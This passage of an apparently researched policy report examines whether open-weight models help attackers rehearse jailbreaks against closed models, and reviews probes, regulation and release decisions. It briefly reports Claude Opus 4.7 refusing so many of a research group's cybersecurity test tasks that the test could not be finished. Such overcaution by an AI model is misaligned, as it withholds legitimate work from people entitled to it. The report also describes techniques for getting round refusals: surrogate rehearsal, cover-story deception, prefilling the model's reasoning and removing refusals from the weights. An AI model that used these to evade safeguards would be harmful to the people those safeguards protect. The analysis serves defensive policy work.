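Closed developers have white-box access to their own models, so they can tamper with them, study their internals and train defences on them without needing open models. The direct gain from open models therefore goes mostly to people outside these companies. Closed products benefit only if the outsiders' ideas reach their developers.

At least one idea from research on open models has probably reached the defences of a closed one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that, like Anthropic's, read a model's internal states. According to the paper, its findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper credits several designs to earlier researchers, including a 2025 design that gives more weight to the most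 informative parts of a prompt. People outside the large companies can usually read internal states only in open models, so some of this earlier work probably depended on them.

Google's team still had to design new probes itself, because probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. Its best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute. The team tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its own collection of cyber requests, which no open model could have supplied. It also says that its techniques don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

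Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini drew on open models, but it also built on Anthropic's published work on probes, including a design for handling long prompts. A closed company can share a method without sharing a model, and its competitors can apply the method to their own models if they have the weights.

Other weaknesses exist only in the finished product. Anthropic found that bugs in its infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier itself was sound. People studying a copy of an open model will not find those bugs. No study has measured how much outside research on open models reaches closed products, and one partly documented case is not enough for an estimate.

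### Whether defences transfer as attacks do

A jailbreak is only text or a picture, so an attacker can send it to another model unchanged, but many defences are harder to transfer. A probe reads the internal states of a particular model, and those states change when the developer changes the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Das and Fioretto trained probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The probes lost accuracy at most layers, and the paper recommends retraining them after such changes.

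The loss isn't always serious. The 2026 study applied its own probes to the same pair of models and found that the false-alarm rate at a fixed setting changed by less than a factor of two. But a company that copied a probe from an open model to an unrelated closed one would have no reason to expect it to work at all. The general method transfers, but someone with the closed model's weights has to rebuild the defence.

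Classifiers that read only text are more portable. In July 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. A small company could put it in front of almost any model, but attackers can also practise against it, as they can with Llama Guard.

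Transfer therefore somewhat favours the attacker, who can send hundreds of jailbreaks to a closed model and needs only one to work. A defence that stops most attacks on an open model may still leave a gap on the closed one. The test sets are the exception, because they transfer to closed models for the same reason the attacks do.

### Access for vetted researchers

A closed provider could instead give selected outsiders deeper access to its own model, such as a version without refusals or classifiers, or permission to read its internal states on the company's computers. Anthropic already exempts some vetted customers from its safeguards, though it does this to let them do their work.

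This would be better than an open model for studying one particular product, because researchers would learn about Claude or Gemini directly instead of guessing from a smaller model. They would also avoid the refusals that the French non-profit SaferAI ran into. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's cybersecurity tasks that the group couldn't finish the test, whereas the open model GLM-5.2 refused none.

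Vetted access would be a poorer substitute for public criticism. The company would choose who got access and might restrict what they could publish. Other teams could repeat an experiment only if they also had access and the model was still available. Che's team could release its 64 altered models for anyone to examine, but a provider is unlikely to let researchers release altered copies of Claude.

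AISI kept its attack private but published the results on models that anyone can download. As a compromise, a provider could similarly let AISI tamper with a closed model and publish how well the defences held up, without releasing the model or the attack. Outsiders would have to trust AISI, but they would no longer have to rely on the provider's own account.

### Replies to the letter

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter within days. He agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition, and said Anthropic had never called for a ban on them. But he rejected the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while developing a defence would take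 years.

That example is about the damage a misused model could do. It doesn't show that open models hinder research on safeguards, and Amodei offered no evidence that they do. He wanted such questions settled by testing both open and closed models before release. He also mentioned that Anthropic had worked with another company, AE Studio, on training methods that might make open models safer.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also thought supporters overstated the defensive value. He argued that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A closed provider facing jailbreaks is better placed than the hospital because it can retrain a classifier quickly. His point applies better to companies that run an open model themselves and must make their own fixes.

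Outsiders can find many failures in closed models through ordinary access, though they have more trouble explaining them without the weights. FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without having the weights of either. This also weakens the letter's case against closed models, which the signatories warn may fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and computing services that people use to run open ones.

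The benefit also depends on which models researchers already have. Zhang's team needed only four small models, one of them from 2023, and Che's team needed only Llama 3 8B. A developer who publishes weights in 2026 can't count discoveries made on those models as benefits of its own release. If it argues that its model adds little risk because attackers already have good surrogates, it also has to accept that defenders already have good models to study.

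A new release helps defenders more when it has something older models lack, such as greater size or a newer design. Angell's team left mixture-of-experts models to future work, and Che's team warns that other models may behave differently from Llama 3. A large open model closely related to a current closed one would help answer both questions, but it would also be the kind of surrogate attackers would most want.

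## How laws and official guidance treat the risk

Governments have mentioned the risk that a new open model could help attackers break another developer's closed model, but mainly in non-binding guidance. The binding laws on advanced AI clearly require large developers to consider harm done with their own models. It is much less clear whether these laws cover harm that an attacker does with a competitor's model after practising on the developer's open one.

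### NTIA's 2024 report

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of models with openly available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. NTIA received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

One sentence in the *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report concerns rehearsal. NTIA wrote that experiments on open weights help researchers prepare for unknown attacks, but that the same work can show attackers new ways into closed models. An open model is easier to tamper with, and what works on it may carry over because the two kinds of model can have traits in common.

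The footnote cites only the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues for the claim that a method of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude. The claim is a second-hand account of the suffix experiment by Zou's team, and it repeats the earlier paper's overstatement about Claude.

NTIA's chapter examines at length how open models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Under cyberattacks, it adds that people could use open models to exploit weaknesses in other AI models. It doesn't develop this point, and its examples are data poisoning, prompt injection and data extraction rather than jailbreaks.

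NTIA said it was unclear how the risk from jailbreaking future closed models compares with the risk from modifying open ones when it comes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This treats the two as separate ways to get the same help. An attacker who rehearses on an open model combines them, so the comparison wouldn't measure how much the open model helps him break the closed one.

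### Applying NTIA's test to rehearsal

NTIA counted a risk of open weights as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. The risk is greater with large general-purpose models than with other technology, including AI models that have fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. Future open models would add to the risk beyond what existing ones already allow.

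Rehearsal clearly meets the first condition. The size condition is harder to meet, because Lin's team got most of its requests past o4-mini after rehearsing on a model with only 8 billion parameters. Under NTIA's test, only the extra help from a bigger surrogate would count against large open models. Some evidence suggests that bigger surrogates work better, but it is limited.

The condition about future models is the baseline problem discussed earlier, but NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

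### What became of the recommendation

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises against restrictions "at this time" and recommends monitoring. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

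NTIA wanted the government to monitor, among other things, what it called the policymaking runway, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. It listed ten features that could help decide which models to watch, including the computing power used in training and the number of users. The list doesn't include similarity to a closed product, although NTIA said it wasn't exhaustive. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

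President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The advice not to restrict open weights still stands, and some of the monitoring continues. For example, CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models helps estimate the runway, but a capability test doesn't measure how well a model would work as a surrogate.

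### NIST's guidance

The clearest official statement about rehearsal comes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) calls open-weight models "feasible attack vectors for transferability attacks on closed systems" because universal triggers, such as the 2023 suffixes, carry over to other models. It cites the paper by Zou's team for this, but the passage omits the later finding that such triggers transfer inconsistently.

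Vassilev and colleagues mostly suggest defences for the provider under attack, such as safety training, classifiers, monitoring and limits on the number of queries. They also say that limiting the release of public information and "artifacts" may make attacks harder. A company could take that as a reason not to publish an open-weight model related to its closed one, though the passage concerns how companies offer their own models to users. They add that such limits may get in the way of good uses. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't have "the force or effect of law".

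NIST's other relevant document, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is also voluntary. TechFreedom (2024), an advocacy group, complained that the first draft ignored NTIA's marginal-risk analysis. The second draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". NIST (2025) took comments on it until 15 March 2025.

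Under the draft, developers should write threat profiles before training a model. A profile describes who might misuse the model, the steps they would take, and the harms the model could help them cause. A developer could include the use of its model to rehearse attacks on other models, since that helps an attacker cause harm. But the profile is about misuse of "the model", and the draft's tests and safeguards concern the developer's own product. The draft lists roles for eight other groups, from cloud companies to the public, but none for competitors whose models might be vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

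Its recommendations for closed providers are more demanding. Testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should compare the testers' resources with an attacker's and make up for any gap. This comes close to recommending tests with surrogate models, though the guidance doesn't mention them.

### Risk catalogues and international reports

Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) compiled a catalogue of risks to support European standards for general-purpose AI. According to its entry on this problem, quoted in PromptRiskDB's *Transferable adversarial attacks from open to closed-source models*, attacks developed on open models can transfer to closed models "in some cases", despite the closed provider's defences, and people can generate these attacks automatically. The entry gives no success rates.

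PromptRiskDB, an online database, lists countermeasures such as model hardening and guardrails, most of which the provider under attack would have to implement. The database has no legal force, but it could gain some if European standards bodies adopted its contents, because companies can use approved standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 summarise research for governments and don't create duties for developers. A developer could therefore ignore the 2026 edition's warning about similar closed models, mentioned earlier, without breaking a rule.

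### Whose model the laws cover

Suppose company A publishes an open model. An attacker practises on it, then jailbreaks company B's closed model and gets help with a weapon. If company B is large enough for the laws below to apply, it has to consider this kind of harm because the help came from its own product. Whether company A has to consider it depends on a few words in each law.

| Law | Developers covered | Key words |
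|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | A release that "will materially contribute to" mass harm in an incident involving "a frontier model" |
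| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Harm "caused or materially enabled by" a release |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Open models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the market, so a developer could have to assess dangers that stem from publication. The Act's preamble also lists release strategy as a factor in systemic risk.

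But the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A's model is a good surrogate mainly because it resembles B's, and even a fairly weak model might do. A could therefore argue that the danger doesn't come from its model's capabilities. The text also allows a regulator to answer that the danger comes from B's capabilities, because the definition doesn't specify whose capabilities count.

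The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter doesn't list making a competitor's product easier to jailbreak as a separate risk, though doing so could contribute to several of the four.

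The chapter also calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. This concerns the safeguards on each developer's own model, so it covers jailbreaks of B's model however the attacker found them. Meta, a well-known publisher of open weights, refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

California's law, in force since January 2026, can be read more broadly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve "a frontier model" doing something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, but the definition doesn't require that model to be the developer's own. Read literally, it covers A if publishing A's model materially contributed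 to what the attacker got from B's.

In practice the duty would still be narrow. A's own model must exceed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter surrogates in the transfer studies are almost certainly far below it. A small open model could fall outside the definition even if its developer also sells a frontier model that the law covers.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it judges whether a model has "capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. Similarity to another company's product isn't a capability in the usual sense. The law requires developers to publish their plans and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't ban risky releases. So even on the broad reading, A would mainly have to address rehearsal in a document.

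In June 2025, New York's legislators first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's phrase "materially enabled" could describe what a surrogate does for an attacker. But the bill also protected developers when another person caused the harm, unless the developer's actions were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The tracing problem described earlier would make it hard to prove that A's release was a substantial factor.

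Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban on risky releases and brought it much closer to California's law. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, therefore raises much the same question as California's about the phrase "a frontier model".

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants states including California, New York and Illinois to have similar laws that Congress could then turn into a national standard, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If Illinois uses California's definition, its law will also leave unclear whether the incident may involve another developer's model. Any of these states could settle this by adding one sentence. But federal law could override some state rules first. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would do so temporarily.

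### The 2026 US framework

The federal government's own system covers only closed models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers submit advanced models to federal agencies for a cybersecurity review before release (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The review can last up to 30 days. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence (Gao).

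The White House hasn't published the framework, so its details are hard to check. Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote in August that only companies that might take part would see it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The threshold for models to qualify is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

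People briefed on the White House meetings said the framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt, and The Next Web described this as the position "so far".

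If these accounts are right, B can have its model reviewed before release but A can't. Reviewing B's model could still help against rehearsal, because the White House asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Reviewers could make jailbreaks on the best open models and try them on B's nearly finished product. None of the published accounts mentions such a test, and it would miss any surrogate released after the review, which could be as soon as a week later.

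The framework is voluntary, but Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company can't refuse to cooperate once the White House considers its model a security risk. The June export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from a closed provider, had already shown this.

The exemption also draws criticism because many of the best open models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some experts in the article warn that the framework could give Chinese companies an advantage. The government has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them. These might reduce their use by American businesses, but an attacker who already has the weights could keep using them to rehearse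 attacks.

China's own rules are unlikely to address this risk either. Graham Webster of Stanford University says they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology (The Next Web). Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

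Each company's promises under the US AI accord concern its own models. If Meta published a model that helped attackers jailbreak Claude, an auditor could find all of Meta's controls in order, because the accord doesn't cover how a release affects other companies' products. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't set a common testing method for auditors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They include companies that mainly sell closed models and companies that publish open ones, so they could use the meetings to agree to test new open models as surrogates or to warn each other before releasing them. Any such agreement would be voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

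## Whether the risk has changed any release decision

Governments mostly let developers ignore the help that an open model might give to people attacking other models. A developer could still consider this risk voluntarily, and its published reasons for a release might then mention it.

A fair test is whether the developer's own documents cite attacks that transfer to other models as a reason to publish weights, delay them, alter the model first or keep it private. One company might hold a model back because attackers could use it to develop attacks on closed models, while another might publish one partly so that researchers could find flaws that closed models share. General warnings about misuse don't count, because they nearly always concern what people could do with the released model itself. Critics' theories about a company's motives don't count either. The test will miss any decision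 that a company made for this reason but never explained.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented case. The question of rehearsal would naturally arise there because OpenAI also sells closed models with similar training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a level in OpenAI's safety policy, and in biology it means giving novices real help to create a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

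For the first question, OpenAI tested two threats on its own model. An attacker might train the model to stop refusing, or might also train it to be better at a dangerous subject. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. OpenAI then trained one copy in biology, with web browsing and data from experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

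The biology copy beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the rest. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. The hacking copy scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither copy reached High.

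For the second question, OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model. It added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through the work. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model, so it probably understated what attackers could do with the others.

OpenAI also used o3 as a closed model for comparison. In biology it used a version without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model or by splitting a harmful question into harmless ones. In cybersecurity it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

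Neither the model card nor the main text of the paper mentions whether jailbreaks developed on gpt-oss also work on other models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b against known jailbreaks, and the model gave acceptable answers about 98% to 99% of the time, much like OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. But OpenAI compared only the overall rates, not whether the same jailbreaks worked on both models.

The model card does contain evidence that gpt-oss might be a good surrogate. OpenAI says it trained the models with techniques similar to those it used for o3, which gave them a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. It also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove dangerous material from the training data. Angell's team found that related models tend to share jailbreaks, but a similar personality is only weak evidence that two models are alike internally.

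OpenAI mainly tested for attackers who modify the model. Its stated principle is to test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Someone who uses gpt-oss to rehearse an attack on a closed model doesn't need to modify gpt-oss, and can rehearse with far less than a million dollars of computing. Rodríguez Béjar's team later used this approach successfully against GPT-5. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, so it could probably have run a similar experiment before releasing either.

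The reviewers OpenAI hired, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined a proposal for a combined score that accounted for closed models' refusals. The score might have shown how well an open model could answer the questions closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused its test questions, with one exception, so the score would reveal little. The proposal came closer to the subject of rehearsal, but it still treated the open model as a second source of answers rather than a target for practising attacks.

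### An open safety classifier

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight safety classifiers that label content according to a policy written by the company using them. Rehearsal is a concern with these models, as it is with Llama Guard, because an attacker can practise against them in private.

The published summary of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) doesn't mention the risk that attackers could practise against the classifier. OpenAI judged that its worst-case work on gpt-oss also applied to the new models, because it had trained them on no additional biology or cybersecurity data. It did consider one unintended use, and checked how the models behave as chatbots, a use it advises against but can't prevent.

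The design might protect companies a little, because each company can keep its written policy secret. An attacker would then have the classifier but not the rules it applies. That helps most when the policy is unusual. But most companies ban the same things, such as help with weapons, so an attacker could write a plausible version of those rules and practise against it.

### Inkling and risk beyond existing open models

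Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) says neither is among the most capable models available. The company therefore mainly considered whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, suitability for customising or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

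The company tested the models in three ways. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge, direct requests for harmful help, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with innocent lookalikes. Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked at general misuse.
- Handshake AI looked at conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked at whether the models scheme or sabotage their work.

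A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the models' most harmful capabilities. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Existing open models are also the right baseline for judging a new surrogate. But the tests measured what Inkling itself would do, and none of the four areas assigned to outsiders was the security of other companies' models.

A transfer test would have been worthwhile for this release. Inkling accepts images, and attackers need a model's weights most for image jailbreaks. FAR.AI, one of the organisations with early access, also tests closed models for jailbreaks. It could have made jailbreaks on Inkling and tried them on closed products before the public had the weights.

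Thinking Machines' general approach to release would leave room for such a test. The company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and it proposes widening access in stages, for instance through monitored access or vetted users. Its two examples of readiness are organisations that can patch their systems quickly and research on defensive tools, and it says there are many more. Another could be that closed providers had already tested their products against the new model.

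### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said it used the time to finish safety evaluation and hardening, according to the blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the model's hacking ability. It contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the two companies' most capable hacking models.

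The delay did change a release, and the developer gave a safety reason for it. But the reported reason is what GLM-5.3 itself can do to software, so the delay doesn't pass the test. It could still have given closed providers useful notice if any had been among the partners.

The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download a model, since of these only the refusal training comes with the weights.

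### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

Anthropic has strong reasons to complain if an open model makes Claude easier to attack. On 29 September 2026 it published a detailed criticism of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In their opening summary, Fasano and colleagues identify direct misuse as the danger. They write that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards, and that this significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

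They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could be due to chance. In a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

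Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 directly. With less than an hour of human attention over a day, it found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, for about $20 at Z.ai's prices (Vonk).

CAISI gave a less favorable assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far but putting it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, which partly explains why its figures differ from Anthropic's. The gap matters for rehearsal because it suggests that some attackers who can run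 GLM-5.3 on their own computers would still gain from getting past a closed model's safeguards.

Anthropic then tested three ways round GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts for each variant.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the model with a cover story | 64% | Refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Not possible through Anthropic's interface |
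| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Not possible without the weights |

Fasano and colleagues say that these three attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. As Vonk points out, an outsider can try only the first on Claude. The other two failed because Anthropic doesn't let customers do them. That is an advantage of a closed model, but it doesn't show whether Claude would resist a jailbreak made on GLM-5.3.

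The cover story is the closest the analysis comes to a transfer experiment, because Anthropic tried the same approach on both models. It worked on GLM-5.3 nearly two times in three and did not work on Claude. That is mildly reassuring for Anthropic, but the researchers used a simple deception and had no need to refine it. An attacker using GLM-5.3 as a surrogate would try hundreds of versions, keep the most reliable ones, and only then try them on Claude.

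Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the model's refusals, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The modified model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had posted their own modified versions online within days of the release. Like other abliterated models, these versions are more dangerous to use directly but probably make poorer practice targets.

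Other sources also describe the danger as coming from the open model itself. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, writes that Anthropic is concerned about who can get hold of the model and change it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists removable safeguards, redistribution and unmonitored private use as dangers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this issue because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its own models. The analysis ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, thinks Anthropic's concern may be both genuine and convenient.

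### Other open releases and models kept private

None of these four releases passes the test, but they don't show whether the risk changed release decisions at Meta, Google, xAI or Moonshot, which have also published weights. OpenAI says the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. A refusal rate describes the model as released, and two models with the same rate could differ greatly as surrogates for a closed model.

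The survey by Casper and colleagues gives slightly broader evidence about delays. It found no mention of staged releases for safety in the documentation it covered, so none of those developers documented staging a release because of rehearsal. The survey does not show whether any of them altered or withheld a model for that reason.

Decisions to withhold a model are harder to study because companies have little reason to explain them, whereas they usually describe how they tested the models they publish. Anthropic did explain why it restricted Mythos Preview. It expected other developers' models to gain the same hacking ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. That decision concerned who could use a closed model, so the risk of attackers rehearsing on open weights didn't arise.

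Retired closed models would be a more revealing case. A company that stops selling a model could publish its weights at little commercial cost, but the old model might closely resemble its replacement. If so, attackers would gain an unusually good surrogate for a product still on sale, and much of the harm would fall on the company itself. But the developer would have at least three other reasons to withhold the weights: the old model might still be dangerous to use directly, its weights might reveal trade secrets, and competitors could build on it. A refusal would therefore show that rehearsal risk affected the decision only if the developer gave it as a reason.

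### Why developers might not give this reason

Developers may think the effect is too small to mention. That would have been a defensible view in August 2025. The 2023 suffix attack had worked on several closed models, but the wider tests of 2024 had mostly failed, and nobody had yet published the conversations that carried over from gpt-oss to GPT-5. However, OpenAI's paper lists several reasons why its estimate of marginal risk might be wrong, including differences between models that its tests don't capture, such as how easy they are to fine-tune and how often they make things up. A team that had considered the model's value as a surrogate and dismissed it could have added it to that list, so its absence weakens this explanation.

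The choice of baseline may also hide the effect. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent a jailbroken closed model. This assumes that attackers can already get all of the closed model's capabilities, so a surrogate couldn't help them further. The assumption was close to true for cybersecurity in 2025, because the ordinary o3 almost never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks and attackers would rarely have needed a jailbreak.

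OpenAI's 2025 method for assessing a release leaves out the safeguards on closed models, which is harder to justify now. Anthropic's classifiers block many cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. A developer that copied the method today would be ignoring barriers that closed providers have built since then, and that an attacker might get through by rehearsing on an open-weight model.

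The baseline doesn't explain the Inkling decision, because Thinking Machines compared its models with other open ones. If anyone measured how well each model works as a surrogate for closed models, that comparison would show whether a new model was better. OpenAI itself warned against relying on marginal risk alone, since each release in a series could add a little risk until the total became dangerous.

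Another possibility is that developers leave out the risk because the harm falls on other companies. This fits Z.ai better than OpenAI. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools too. A company that objects to closed access on principle is unlikely to hold back a model to protect closed products. But OpenAI would have borne some of the harm itself if attackers had used gpt-oss to break ChatGPT. It didn't raise the subject in its model card either, so this can't be the whole explanation in its case.

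Developers may instead have discussed the risk in private. OpenAI says its paper doesn't determine the overall risk of the release, and that its final decision also considers threat models and available safeguards. It published the 11 recommendations it acted on and the three urgent ones it declined, which leaves eight unpublished, and one of those could have concerned rehearsal. OpenAI would have had good reason to keep it private, because announcing that its free model helps people attack its paid one would invite them to try.

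Private discussion can't have changed the outcome much, though. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss and says the models behave like those in ChatGPT. If anyone inside the company argued for withholding them or making them less like its closed models, the argument failed or led to changes too small for OpenAI to mention. Such an argument might also have led OpenAI to strengthen the closed models, which would be sensible but wouldn't change the release.

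The most likely explanation is that developers organise their release assessments around what a model can do, and being a good surrogate for attacks on another model isn't an ability of that kind. OpenAI's safety policy tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Thinking Machines Lab asks which harmful tasks a model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. A model could do poorly at hacking and biology, and so pass all of these checks, while responding to jailbreaks almost exactly as a closed product does. Staff who followed these procedures carefully would never assess that similarity, whatever they thought of the risk.
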